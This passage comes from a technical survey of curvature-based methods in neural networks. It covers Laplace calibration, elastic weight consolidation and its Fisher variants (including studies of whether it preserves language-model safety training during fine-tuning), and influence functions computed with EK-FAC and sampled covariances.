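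Curved valleys can't explain these failures, since the scores are linear in the trained weights and the penalty leaves a single minimum. Averaging over weights isn't the cause in itself either. Of the tested methods that need only the training data, the best calibrated averages over the full posterior instead of its Gaussian approximation, with the regularisation chosen by the model evidence. Temperature scaling takes much less computation. It divides the classifier's scores by one constant chosen on held-out data, and it brought the calibration error down to about 0.1%. If calibration on familiar data is the only goal, a tuned δ should therefore be compared with temperature scaling, which needs no Hessian and so isn't affected by flat directions.

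The case for Laplace over temperature scaling is that its variance can grow on unfamiliar inputs, while a single temperature can't adapt to them. But tuning δ on familiar data gives little assurance that the variance will be right on unfamiliar inputs. In the model trained only on (1,0), the predicted variance for similar validation inputs is 1/(n + δ). If n is 10,000, this is nearly the same for δ = 0.01 and δ = 1, so the validation data give no reason to prefer either. At the input (0,1), the variance comes entirely from the prior and is 100 times larger with δ = 0.01 than with δ = 1.

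Trained networks show this problem in part. Roy and colleagues measured how often a random image from an unfamiliar dataset gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, where chance is 50%. For networks trained on MNIST digits, linearized Laplace reached 76% with clothing images and 60% with handwritten letters. The diffusion reached 91% and 63%, and sampled Laplace was at chance on both.

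Even a perfect posterior over the weights would cover only the functions the network can represent. The two-weight network multiplies its input by ab, so for an input of 10 it predicts 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1. But if the true relation is the square of the input, which also fits the training data because every training input is 1, the correct output is 100.

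## Does elastic weight consolidation protect what a model has learned?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses the same Gaussian as a Laplace approximation, but as a penalty on weight changes instead of a distribution to sample from. EWC still runs when a weight has zero curvature, but it leaves that weight unprotected. On benchmarks where a network learns several image tasks in turn, EWC prevents much of the forgetting. In a 2025 comparison on a language model's safety training, EWC did far worse than replaying a few hundred safety examples.

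### From a posterior to a penalty

Suppose a network with weights w\* has learned an old task from data D₁ and must now learn a new one from data D₂, without access to D₁. If the two datasets are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule gives

log p(w | D₁, D₂) = log p(D₂ | w) + log p(w | D₁) + constant.

The first term on the right is minus the total loss on the new task. The second contains everything the old data imply about the weights, and it is intractable for a real network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who introduced EWC in 2017, replaced it with a Gaussian centred on w\* whose precision, the inverse of its covariance, is the old task's Fisher matrix F. Minus the logarithm of that Gaussian is ½(w − w\*)ᵀF(w − w\*) plus a constant. The formula contains the precision and not the covariance, so there is nothing to invert. They also kept only the diagonal of F, so training on the new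 task minimises

L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ\*)².

If F is an average over n₁ old examples and L_new an average over n₂ new ones, the derivation gives λ = n₁/n₂. In practice, users tune λ.

A weight with Fᵢ = 0 has no penalty, so training on the new task can move it any distance. But Fᵢ = 0 only means that a small change to that weight alone leaves the old outputs unchanged to first order. In the two-weight network with a target output of 0, both weights have Fᵢ = 0 at the centre of the cross of minima, a = b = 0. Moving either weight alone leaves the output at 0, but moving both to 1 changes the output to 1 with no penalty.

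Dead ReLU units cause the same problem in larger networks. All 795 weights attached to a dead unit in the MNIST network have zero Fisher information on the old task. If the unit is active on the new task's images, training can change these weights without penalty, and the unit may then become active on the old images too.

### The penalty in a curved valley

In the two-weight network at (1,1), both diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix are 1, so EWC pulls both weights equally toward their old values. With λ = 1, the penalty for a step of length t is ½t² in every direction, but the original loss actually rises by t⁴/8 along the valley and about t² across it.

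Now suppose the output for a new task is the hidden unit's value, a, which must equal some target. The model can solve both tasks perfectly, because b can shrink to keep ab = 1. The table shows where training ends with λ = 1, using either the diagonal or the full Fisher matrix.

| Target for a | Penalty | Final (a, b) | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Diagonal | (1.05, 1) | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
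| 1.1 | Full matrix | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 2 | Diagonal | (1.5, 1) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | Full matrix | (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |

For the small change, the full matrix is clearly better. For the large one, it leads to the weights (2,0), where the network outputs zero on the old task. Raising λ doesn't help, because (2,0) lies along the flat direction from (1,1) and so has no penalty. The diagonal's penalty along the valley is unjustified, but it acts like damping here because it keeps the weights closer to where the quadratic model holds.

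### More than two tasks

With a third task, the original method adds a second penalty, centred on the weights reached after the second task. Huszár pointed out in 2018 that this counts the first task twice, because those weights already reflect it. Take a single weight w and three tasks with losses ½w², ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 2)². The total loss is lowest at w = 1. With λ = 1, EWC reaches 0 after the first task and correctly reaches ½ after the second. On the third task, separate penalties centred on 0 and ½ lead to 0.83 instead of 1.

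Huszár's correction uses one penalty, centred on the latest weights and weighted by the sum of the Fisher values from all earlier tasks. In the example, this penalty is (w − ½)², which leads to exactly 1. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) adopts this form for low-rank fine-tuning. The correction is exact only if the losses are quadratic. Otherwise, curvature changes with the weights, and the first task's Fisher values describe it at weights the network has since left.

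### Five ways to compute the Fisher

The original paper did not describe its Fisher computation in detail, and later implementations differ. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of them on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, which divide ten image classes into five tasks of two classes each. The network has a separate output layer for each task and is given the task each image belongs to.

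The exact version goes through every old training image and every possible label, weighting each label by the probability the network gives it. One shortcut does this for only 500 images. Another draws a single label per image from the network's predictions, and a third uses the label in the data, which gives the empirical Fisher. The crudest version averages the gradients over a batch of 128 images before squaring them. Van de Ven found this version in two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, and thinks it is probably the most widely used. The table shows each version's average accuracy over 30 runs, using that version's best λ.

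| Fisher computation | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.4% | 69.5% | 627 s |
| Exact | 99.1% | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 images | 98.9% | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One sampled label | 99.1% | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 99.1% | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Empirical, batches of 128 | 99.1% | 83.4% | 667 s |

Every version of elastic weight consolidation prevents most of the forgetting. On CIFAR-10, the exact versions lead the empirical Fisher by 1.6 points, which Van de Ven calls substantially better, but that is only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference if the runs are independent. Using the exact computation on 500 images still seems the best trade-off between accuracy and computing time, since it takes hardly longer than the crudest version.

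The choice has a much larger effect on λ. On Split MNIST, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, because it averages gradients before squaring them, and gradients from different images largely cancel at the end of training. If they are independent with mean zero, averaging 128 of them first makes the result 128 times smaller. Van de Ven therefore advises against copying λ from another paper. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) and *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) both set λ to 0.5 for their EWC baselines, but that value can give a strong penalty or almost none, depending on how the Fisher is computed.

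*Fishers for Free* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) shows that using the wrong scale for the Fisher can remove the benefit of EWC. It replaces the empirical Fisher with a running average of squared batch gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps during training. On CIFAR-100 images split into ten tasks, EWC reached 76.0% with the empirical Fisher and 75.3% with Adam's average after rescaling. Without rescaling and with λ unchanged, it reached 61.5%, no better than the baseline's 61.8%.

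It is less clear what that baseline was, because Li and colleagues describe it once as training without regularization and once as a penalty with the identity matrix in place of the Fisher. Only a comparison with the identity-matrix penalty would show that it matters which weights the penalty protects. If the baseline had no penalty, the 14-point gap could come from keeping all the weights close to their earlier values. The benefit disappeared when the network had to choose among all 100 classes without knowing the task. EWC then scored 5.8% and the baseline 5.9%.

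What elastic weight consolidation protects also depends on the data used to compute the Fisher. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) computes the empirical Fisher on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, to protect what the language model Gemma2 learned in pretraining. The resulting penalty does little to protect weights that matter only for kinds of knowledge MMLU doesn't test.

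### Confident predictions and shrinking Fisher values

The Fisher values also shrink as the network assigns higher probability to the right answers. With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the right class has a probability of 0.999, the squared derivative for its score, which the empirical Fisher uses, is 0.000001. The true Fisher averages the squared derivative over labels drawn from the model, which gives p(1 − p), or about 0.001, so it shrinks much more slowly.

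Neither the Fisher nor the empirical Fisher is a good predictor of the effect of a large change. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and a single weight equals the log-odds of the right one. At a weight of 7, the right answer has a probability of 99.9%. If new training moves the weight to −3, the probability falls to 4.7% and the loss rises from 0.001 to 3.05. With λ = 1, the penalty for this change is 0.046 using the Fisher and 0.00004 using the empirical Fisher.

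*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports this problem in a network that forecasts battery wear. When the Fisher was computed after convergence, the penalty was only about 0.0001 times the data loss and had no effect. The paper instead computes the Fisher at epoch 10 of each training phase, while the gradients are still large. However, the penalty then protects weight values other than those at which the Fisher was measured.

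A larger λ can't fully compensate, because the contributions of different examples don't shrink equally. A correct answer that the network gave a probability of 0.6 contributes 0.16 to the squared derivative, 160,000 times as much as one it gave 0.999. The penalty therefore mainly protects the answers the network was least sure of.

*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* derives the penalty without using curvature. It starts from the requirement that new training leave the loss on each old example unchanged. To first order, a weight change Δ alters the loss on example n by gₙ·Δ, where gₙ is the gradient of that loss. Summing the squares of these changes over the old examples gives Δᵀ(Σ gₙgₙᵀ)Δ, where Σ gₙgₙᵀ is the empirical Fisher. Examples with small gradients contribute little to this sum. The paper proposes a version that removes the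 effect of gradient size, except where damping dominates.

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) reverses the sign of every class score while computing the penalty. If the network originally gave the right class a probability near 1, the reversal makes that probability close to 0, so p − y is close to −1 and its square is close to 1. The result mostly reflects how strongly each weight affects the right class's score, and no longer estimates curvature.

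The reversed probabilities add up to 1, so the wrong classes share almost all of that total. With 100 classes each share can be small, but with two classes the wrong one counts as much as the right one, contrary to Liu and Chang's argument that the wrong classes contribute little.

The measured gains are large. In one test, a network learned 50 classes of ImageNet photographs, then 50 more in groups of five, without storing old images. Its final accuracy on all 100 classes was 58.9%, compared with 5.8% for ordinary EWC and 13.7% for Memory Aware Synapses, a variant that measures how much each weight affects the size of the outputs. When the network learned all 100 classes in groups of five, the accuracies were 17.2%, 5.3% and 11.5%, respectively. A vision-and-language model that learned four tasks in turn kept an accuracy of 33.6% on the first, compared with 18.7% for EWC, and matched EWC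 on the last.

Some of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Liu and Chang built their image experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries in which van de Ven found the batched version of the empirical Fisher. They define EWC's Fisher using the labels in the data, and they did not compare their method with EWC using the exact Fisher, which shrinks less.

### Beyond the diagonal

Several methods restore the interactions between weights that EWC discards. Rotated EWC first rotates the coordinates within each layer to make the Fisher closer to diagonal. For the two-weight network at (1,1), the new coordinates would be (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and the Fisher would be exactly diagonal, with entries 2 and 0. The penalty would then equal that of the full matrix, so it would also fail at (2,0). Vander Eeckt and Van Hamme (2025) write in *Continual Learning with Quasi-Newton Methods* that Rotated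 EWC rotates the coordinates only for the most recent task and cannot combine the importance of all earlier tasks.

Their own method, CSQN, starts from the Fisher diagonal and adds a correction based on how the Hessian acts on 10 or 20 random directions. It draws these directions from a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the diagonal. Inverting the diagonal brings back the division by zero that EWC avoids, so they first add 0.0001 times the largest diagonal entry to every diagonal entry. The table compares average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training, with 20 directions for CSQN. The Kronecker-factored penalty uses K-FAC for each layer.

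| Benchmark | No penalty | EWC | Kronecker-factored | CSQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST at 20 rotation angles | 58.7% | 79.3% | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 in ten parts | 50.5% | 61.4% | 61.1% | 66.4% |
| TinyImageNet in parts | 23.9% | 44.6% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Five different image datasets | 33.0% | 70.6% | 77.6% | 79.2% |

The Kronecker factors helped greatly in the two small networks, which were used for the rotated digits and the five datasets, but hardly at all in the ResNet-18 networks used for the other two benchmarks. On TinyImageNet, accuracy on old tasks had not fallen under EWC, so there was little to improve.

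Image generators can have an even simpler structure. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the noise is strong, the gradients for different images point in almost the same direction. The empirical Fisher is then close to a multiple of μμᵀ, where μ is the average gradient. For a small model whose full empirical Fisher fitted in memory, keeping only the diagonal gave a relative error near 1, about as bad as replacing the matrix with zero. Any matrix of this form would give a similar error if μ were spread over many weights. If μ has d entries of equal size, the error is √(1 − 1/d), which is already 0.995 for d = 100.

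A rank-1 penalty based on μμᵀ restricts only one direction per task. On its own, this penalty didn't reduce forgetting. Wang and colleagues measured image quality by a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. After the model had learned the MNIST digits in five stages, the average distance was 65.2 with the rank-1 penalty and 62.2 with the diagonal one.

The rank-1 penalty did help when combined with replay, which trains the new model to match its predecessor on generated images of the old classes. Replay alone gave 10.1. Adding the diagonal penalty worsened this to 14.3, while adding the rank-1 penalty instead improved it to 7.6. On 1,000 ImageNet classes learned in 20 stages, the corresponding values were 69.0, 73.8 and 48.5. The proposed explanation is that replay steers training toward weights that suit all the tasks, which EWC needs but can't find by itself.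 Replay also constrains the old outputs directly, so it can correct harmful changes along the directions that the penalty leaves free.

### Does the penalty preserve safety training?

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat this as forgetting and test whether methods for sequential learning prevent it. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation on mathematics problems, film-review sentiment or programming. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got an answer another model judged unsafe, averaged over three test sets.

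They compared EWC with plain fine-tuning and several alternatives. Learning without Forgetting keeps the model's last hidden states on the user's data close to those of the safety-trained model. A-GEM stores safety examples and removes the part of an update that would increase the loss on them. Dark Experience Replay stores safety examples together with the safety-trained model's output scores on them, and penalises departures from those scores. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed by the score on the new task.

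| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |

EWC constrained the model too little on mathematics and too much on programming, so no single change to λ would fix both. Alssum and colleagues did not test an unweighted penalty, so it is unclear whether the Fisher values were wrong or whether any penalty on weight changes would have done as badly. They left EWC out of their next experiment, in which the user's data contain harmful examples.

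The replay methods stored safety examples equal to 5% of the new task's data, or 250 examples for mathematics. Learning without Forgetting stored none, so access to old data doesn't explain its advantage over EWC. Learning without Forgetting constrains what the network computes, so flat directions in the weights don't matter. But it compares the two models only on the user's data. When 20% of the mathematics data was harmful, its attack success rate rose to 55.6%, while Dark Experience Replay's stayed at 3.5%.

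Refresh Learning, another tested method, combines replay with random steps scaled by the inverse Fisher information, computed on the safety data. Attacks on models trained with it succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on each of the three tasks. Unlike EWC, it needs damping for weights with zero Fisher information.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether a Fisher penalty tracks damage to safety. For each model, fine-tuned without EWC, they computed ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher matrix on 100 safe responses. They did this block by block, after a random projection to fewer dimensions. The result is twice the EWC penalty at λ = 1, except that it also includes the off-diagonal entries within each block.

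They fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets. When all weights were trainable, the score was higher for most of the datasets that made the models more harmful. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions chosen for their similarity to harmful data. This set made the models more harmful but scored close to the benign sets. With low-rank adaptation, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Alssum and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation, which may partly explain EWC's poor results.

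Springer and colleagues also argue that a Fisher matrix measured before fine-tuning is valid only very close to the starting weights, because the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move. In the two-weight network, for example, the curvature along (1,−1) rises from 0 at (1,1) to 1.125 at (2,½). In their proofs, they treat the rotation as a minor correction near the starting point, so they do not establish how much it matters over a full fine-tuning run.

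Other safety work relies on the same matrix. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) estimates an empirical Fisher from harmful prompts paired with refusals to measure how sensitive refusals are to changes in each block of weights. If the model already refuses with near certainty, the Fisher values will be small for the reason Liu and Chang describe. *Act on What You See* (2026) uses EWC the other way round, to preserve a robot's considerate behaviour around people while later training teaches it to avoid collisions.

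*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) splits each low-rank update into a part that affects safety and a part that serves the new task, and applies a Fisher-weighted penalty to the safety part. It argues that uniform penalties ignore differences in sensitivity. But it also says refusals often lie in fragile regions of low curvature, where a Fisher penalty is weakest. Springer and colleagues instead place them in directions of high curvature. If refusals do depend on low-curvature directions, an unweighted penalty could protect them better than EWC.

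## What do influence functions measure when the Hessian has no inverse?

Unlike elastic weight consolidation, an influence function inverts its curvature matrix and multiplies the inverse by two gradients. With damping, the resulting score approximates how a network would respond to a change in its data if its weights and predictions had to stay near their current values. In experiments, damped scores match that constrained response well. They are moderately good at predicting the effect of retraining on large random subsets, but poor at predicting the effect of retraining without one example.

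### From a training example to a prediction

Let φ be the quantity of interest, usually the network's loss on a query, and let example i count for slightly more, so that the total training loss L becomes L + εℓᵢ. By the implicit function theorem, the minimum then moves at the rate −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. This is the earlier formula for dw/dε with the sign reversed, because the example gains weight instead of losing it. Invertibility enters at this step. Without it, the theorem guarantees no single path of minima, and the equation for the rate has either no solution or infinitely many. The chain rule then gives the classical formula:

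dφ/dε = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

If φ is the loss on a query, a negative score means the example helps, because giving it more weight lowers that loss. Setting ε = −1 estimates the effect of removing the example.

In the two-weight network at (1,1), the formula can give a definite change in the output without a definite change in the weights. Suppose the target rises from 1 to 1 + ε. The same derivation applies, with −(1,1) in place of ∇ℓᵢ, because that is how the loss gradient changes with the target. The damped inverse moves the weights by ε(1,1)/(2 + γ), so the output rises by

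2ε/(2 + γ).

As γ shrinks, this tends to ε, the same change retraining would give. Retraining doesn't determine the weights in the same way, because moving them along (1,−1) doesn't change the output to first order. For the hidden unit a, the formula gives a rise of ε/2, but retraining from another random start could end near (2,½), changing a by about 1 even if the target stayed the same.

### Do the scores predict retraining?

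Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the formula from robust statistics to modern machine learning. Their implementation needs only gradients and products of the Hessian with a vector. One way to get the inverse from such products is LiSSA, an algorithm that starts with r = v and repeatedly replaces r with

v + r − α(C + γI)r,

where C is the curvature on a small batch and α a small step size. The result approaches the damped inverse times v, divided by α. Zhu and Cangelosi note that this often takes thousands of steps, each at least as expensive as a gradient. Koh and Liang reported that the approximation remained informative even for models "where the theory breaks down", such as non-convex ones.

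Basu, Pope and Feizi disputed this in 2020. They compared influence scores with the results of actually retraining without an example and called the scores fragile. Accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the weight decay, the method of inverting the Hessian and the choice of query. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, then traced the mismatch to five sources:

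- Retraining usually starts from fresh random weights, while the formula describes a move from the trained weights.
- Damping penalises distance from the trained weights.
- Training often stops early, so much of the change on retraining comes simply from training for longer.
- The formula is linear in the example's weight, while the true response is not.
- The solver only approximates the inverse.

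They deleted one random training example at a time, 20 times per network, and measured how far each source moved the network's outputs. All five sources had small effects for logistic regression with weight decay, whose loss has a single isolated minimum. For neural networks, the first three had by far the largest effects. Early stopping had the largest effect in a two-layer transformer trained for ten epochs. More weight decay reduced the total mismatch, as Basu and colleagues had also found, but depth had no strong effect.

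The table gives Bae and colleagues' correlations between influence scores and the change in test loss for networks trained on MNIST digits. Each cell lists the ordinary correlation, then the rank correlation. The last row is the constrained response that they propose as the proper target.

| Compared with | Two hidden layers | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
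| Retraining from the trained weights | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| Constrained response | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation smaller than about 0.44 could easily be due to chance, so most of the values for retraining are compatible with either no relationship or a weak one.

When a network is retrained, deleting one example from thousands barely changes it, while a new random seed can change it a lot. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining results to this randomness. The linear datamodeling score is a less noisy test that involves retraining on many random subsets of the data and correlating the outcomes with the summed influence scores. On a small MNIST network, Ma and Nyarko's estimates had a correlation of only 0.022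 with the effects of single deletions, but a datamodeling score of 0.49.

Influence estimates can get a good datamodeling score and still predict changes of the wrong size. Suppose the two-weight network trains on two examples with input 1 and targets 0.9 and 1.1. Removing the second example lowers the best output by 0.1, but the undamped pseudo-inverse formula predicts a fall of 0.05, because it still uses the curvature of both examples. In this network, removing a fraction p of the data always makes the estimate too small by a factor of 1 − p. Scaling all the estimates by the same factor doesn't change their rank correlation with the true changes, so this error doesn't lower the score. Bae and colleagues found that the error from linearity rose sharply as they removed more examples.

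### The response that damping describes

Bae and colleagues call their target the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of weights w that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(fₖ(w), fₖ(w\*)) − εℓᵢ(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²,

where fₖ is the network's output on training example k and D is the Bregman divergence, which the capability constraint in *CrispEdit* also uses. The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions, the second reduces the weight of example i, and the third penalises changes in the weights. For squared error and cross-entropy, the first term amounts to training on the network's own predictions as labels.

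When ε is zero, the trained weights minimise this objective even if the original training stopped early. The objective's Hessian at those weights is the damped Gauss–Newton matrix G + γI, which is invertible for any positive γ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) checks this invertibility as the last condition for the implicit function theorem. The damped formula is therefore the exact derivative of the constrained response, even if the original Hessian has no inverse.

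The two-weight network at (½,½), with output ¼ and target 1, shows how the constrained response differs from retraining. Continued training would bring the output to 1 whatever the example's weight. In the constrained response, reducing that weight by 1% lowers the output by about 0.0075 when γ is very small. This direction is sensible because the example had been pulling the output up. The exact Hessian has a curvature of −0.25 along (1,1), so using its inverse reverses the sign and gives a rise of 0.015.

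Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile and that the constrained response can be the gold standard for testing them. They argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require exact predictions of retraining. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) follows them by testing its estimates for groups of examples against the constrained response instead of retraining.

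This standard is weak because it contains γ. When γ is far larger than every curvature, the weights hardly move, the linear approximation becomes nearly perfect, and the formula reduces to a product of two gradients. A score that ignores curvature would then agree almost perfectly with its target. High correlations in the last row of the table therefore show that the calculation is accurate for the chosen γ of 0.001, but not that this γ is useful for predicting whether removing certain data would stop a model from behaving dangerously.

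### EK-FAC and language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* targeted the constrained response and used EK-FAC to approximate the damped inverse for language models with about 50 billion weights. EK-FAC starts from K-FAC, which computes two matrices for each layer. One is the average over the examples of the outer products of the layer's inputs, and the other is the same average for its output gradients. The inverse of the Kronecker product of these two small matrices is the Kronecker product of their inverses.

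For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the full curvature block would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while K-FAC's two factors together have about 34 million. K-FAC gets this reduction by treating inputs and output gradients as independent, which can hide flat directions. For example, a weight's input might be 1 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest, while its output gradient is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second. The weight's gradient is the product of the two, so it is always zero, and so is the weight's true curvature. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input (½) by the average squared output gradient (½) and gets a curvature of ¼.

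EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of the K-FAC matrix but measures the average squared gradient along each of them. In this example it would recover the zero. Damping then adds γ to each measured value before dividing. The correction cannot repair wrong eigenvectors, and EK-FAC still ignores interactions between layers.

Researchers disagree about what these scores measure in language models. *Under the Influence* describes the 2023 paper's scores as driven by surface features, while *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that influence reflects shared chains of reasoning. Model size may explain some of the difference, since *Under the Influence* also notes that more abstract matches appear in larger models.

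*Under the Influence* tested the scores more directly by controlling what the training data contained. It removed all sentences with a given grammatical construction or fact from a corpus, trained GPT-2-type models with and without them, and kept the queries that only the full model got right. Each query came with a nearly identical incorrect version. The paper then ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

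For the largest model trained on a general corpus, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the target construction when it was "there are" with a quantifier, but at most 30% did when it was a reflexive such as "himself". A keyword search, which needs no model, reached 100% on reflexives. For facts, influence scores reached at most 35%. These percentages understate how many of the retrieved sentences are relevant, because a sentence outside the removed set can still have a real effect. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

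### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

Kreer and colleagues avoid inversion by asking how the average of φ over a distribution of weights would change. Suppose the weights have a probability density proportional to

exp(−Σ βₖℓₖ(w))

times a prior, with every βₖ equal to 1. Raising βᵢ by a small ε multiplies the density by about 1 − εℓᵢ(w), which shifts probability away from weights that do badly on example i. After renormalising, the average of φ changes by −ε times the covariance of ℓᵢ and φ. The Bayesian influence function is therefore

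−Cov(ℓᵢ(w), φ(w)).

This identity holds exactly under mild conditions and doesn't require a Hessian or even a minimum. If two examples' losses rise and fall together across plausible model weights, their covariance is positive, so training on one example more heavily is predicted to lower the loss on the other.

*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) treats the identity as a case of the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, a general result from physics which states that a system's response to a small push can be predicted from its fluctuations without the push. The paper illustrates the theorem with a simulated grid of small magnets, divided by a wall with one gap. At intermediate temperatures, the fluctuations of a magnet on the left covaried more than 25 times as strongly with the left half as with the right half. One can infer from these fluctuations alone that applying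 a magnetic field to that magnet would mainly affect the left half.

Sampling from all plausible weights of a large network is infeasible, and users usually want to know about the particular network they trained. Kreer and colleagues therefore use the local density

exp(−Σ ℓₖ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

If the training loss is quadratic and w\* is its minimum, this density is a Gaussian with covariance (H + γI)⁻¹. Replacing both ℓᵢ and φ with their linear approximations then gives

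−∇φᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ,

which is the damped classical formula. The next term in Kreer and colleagues' expansion is −½ tr(H_φ Σ Hᵢ Σ), where Σ is the Gaussian's covariance and H_φ and Hᵢ are the Hessians of φ and ℓᵢ. If every curvature of the total loss grows with the number of examples, the first term dominates for large datasets.

In a flat valley, the first term need not dominate. One case is the two-weight network at (1,1) with γ = 1 and 10,000 training examples that all have input 1 and labels averaging 1. For an example with label 1.1, the first term of its influence on its own loss is about −0.000001. The second is −0.005, because the example's loss curves slightly along the flat direction, where the Gaussian has a variance of 1. This second term is an artefact of the Gaussian, which extends in a straight line and so leaves the curved valley. The exact local density stays on the valley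 floor, where the output varies by only about 0.01. Its covariance gives an influence of about −0.000001, which agrees with the damped formula.

The example supports sampling over a Taylor expansion of the loss, provided the sampler moves along the floor of the loss valley. It also shows that the sampled score and the damped formula can agree at a degenerate minimum, even though the Gaussian derivation connecting them fails there.

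### The sampler and its settings

Kreer and colleagues draw weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the method that Lau and colleagues use to estimate the learning coefficient. Each step replaces w with

w − (s/2)[nβ·g(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + noise,

where s is the step size, g is the average gradient on a small batch and the noise is Gaussian with variance s. At every draw, the method records the loss on each training example and each query. At the end, it computes the covariances between these records. A single set of draws gives the influence of every training example on every query, and for text, of every token on every other. In a 2.8-billion-weight model, the most strongly related tokens included "She" and "elle", and "3" and "three".

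The factor β, called the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the loss constrains the samples. When β = 1, nβ is the number of training examples, but Kreer and colleagues tune nβ as a single number. In their CIFAR-10 tests, they set nβ to 200 and γ to 10,000, although the dataset had 47,500 training images. In the damped formula for the average loss, these values correspond to a damping constant of γ/(nβ) = 50. Directions with curvatures well below 50 therefore get nearly the same weight, whether or not they are exactly flat.

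If the chains sample their target density, this setting makes the leading term close to a plain product of gradients except in the steepest directions. In the same experiment, EK-FAC ran with a damping constant of 10⁻⁸. The two methods therefore treated small curvatures in almost opposite ways, so the comparison reflects that difference as well as the effect of replacing an inverse with a covariance.

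### How the sampled scores compare with EK-FAC

On CIFAR-10, Kreer and colleagues retrained a network with about two million weights on 100 random subsets and repeated the experiment five times. The Bayesian scores matched EK-FAC's within the margin of error, though they were slightly better for small datasets and slightly worse for large ones. Both methods consistently beat TRAK and GradSim, a plain product of gradients.

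The methods agreed with each other more closely than repeated runs did. Datamodeling scores varied substantially with the random seed, and Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the test is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. They trained the original network for eight epochs but the retrained ones for only one. They also used a fixed damping constant for EK-FAC, although Wang, Deng and colleagues had found that tuning it can greatly improve classical influence scores.

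The sampled scores did worse than EK-FAC and GradSim on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-million-weight Pythia model on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. The datamodeling score was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for GradSim and 0.110 for the Bayesian method, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13. The Bayesian score was the best from a wide search over settings, and the settings that produced it imply a damping constant of 62.5. With that much damping, a perfect sampler might have been expected to score close to GradSim. Sampling error could explain the shortfall, but so could varying only the attention weights.

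Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampler and don't consider it fundamental. Standard guarantees that the chains reach the intended distribution may fail in degenerate landscapes, and no established theory exists for choosing β and γ. Better samplers could reduce the first problem, but the second is harder to separate from the method because β and γ define the distribution whose covariance the method measures.

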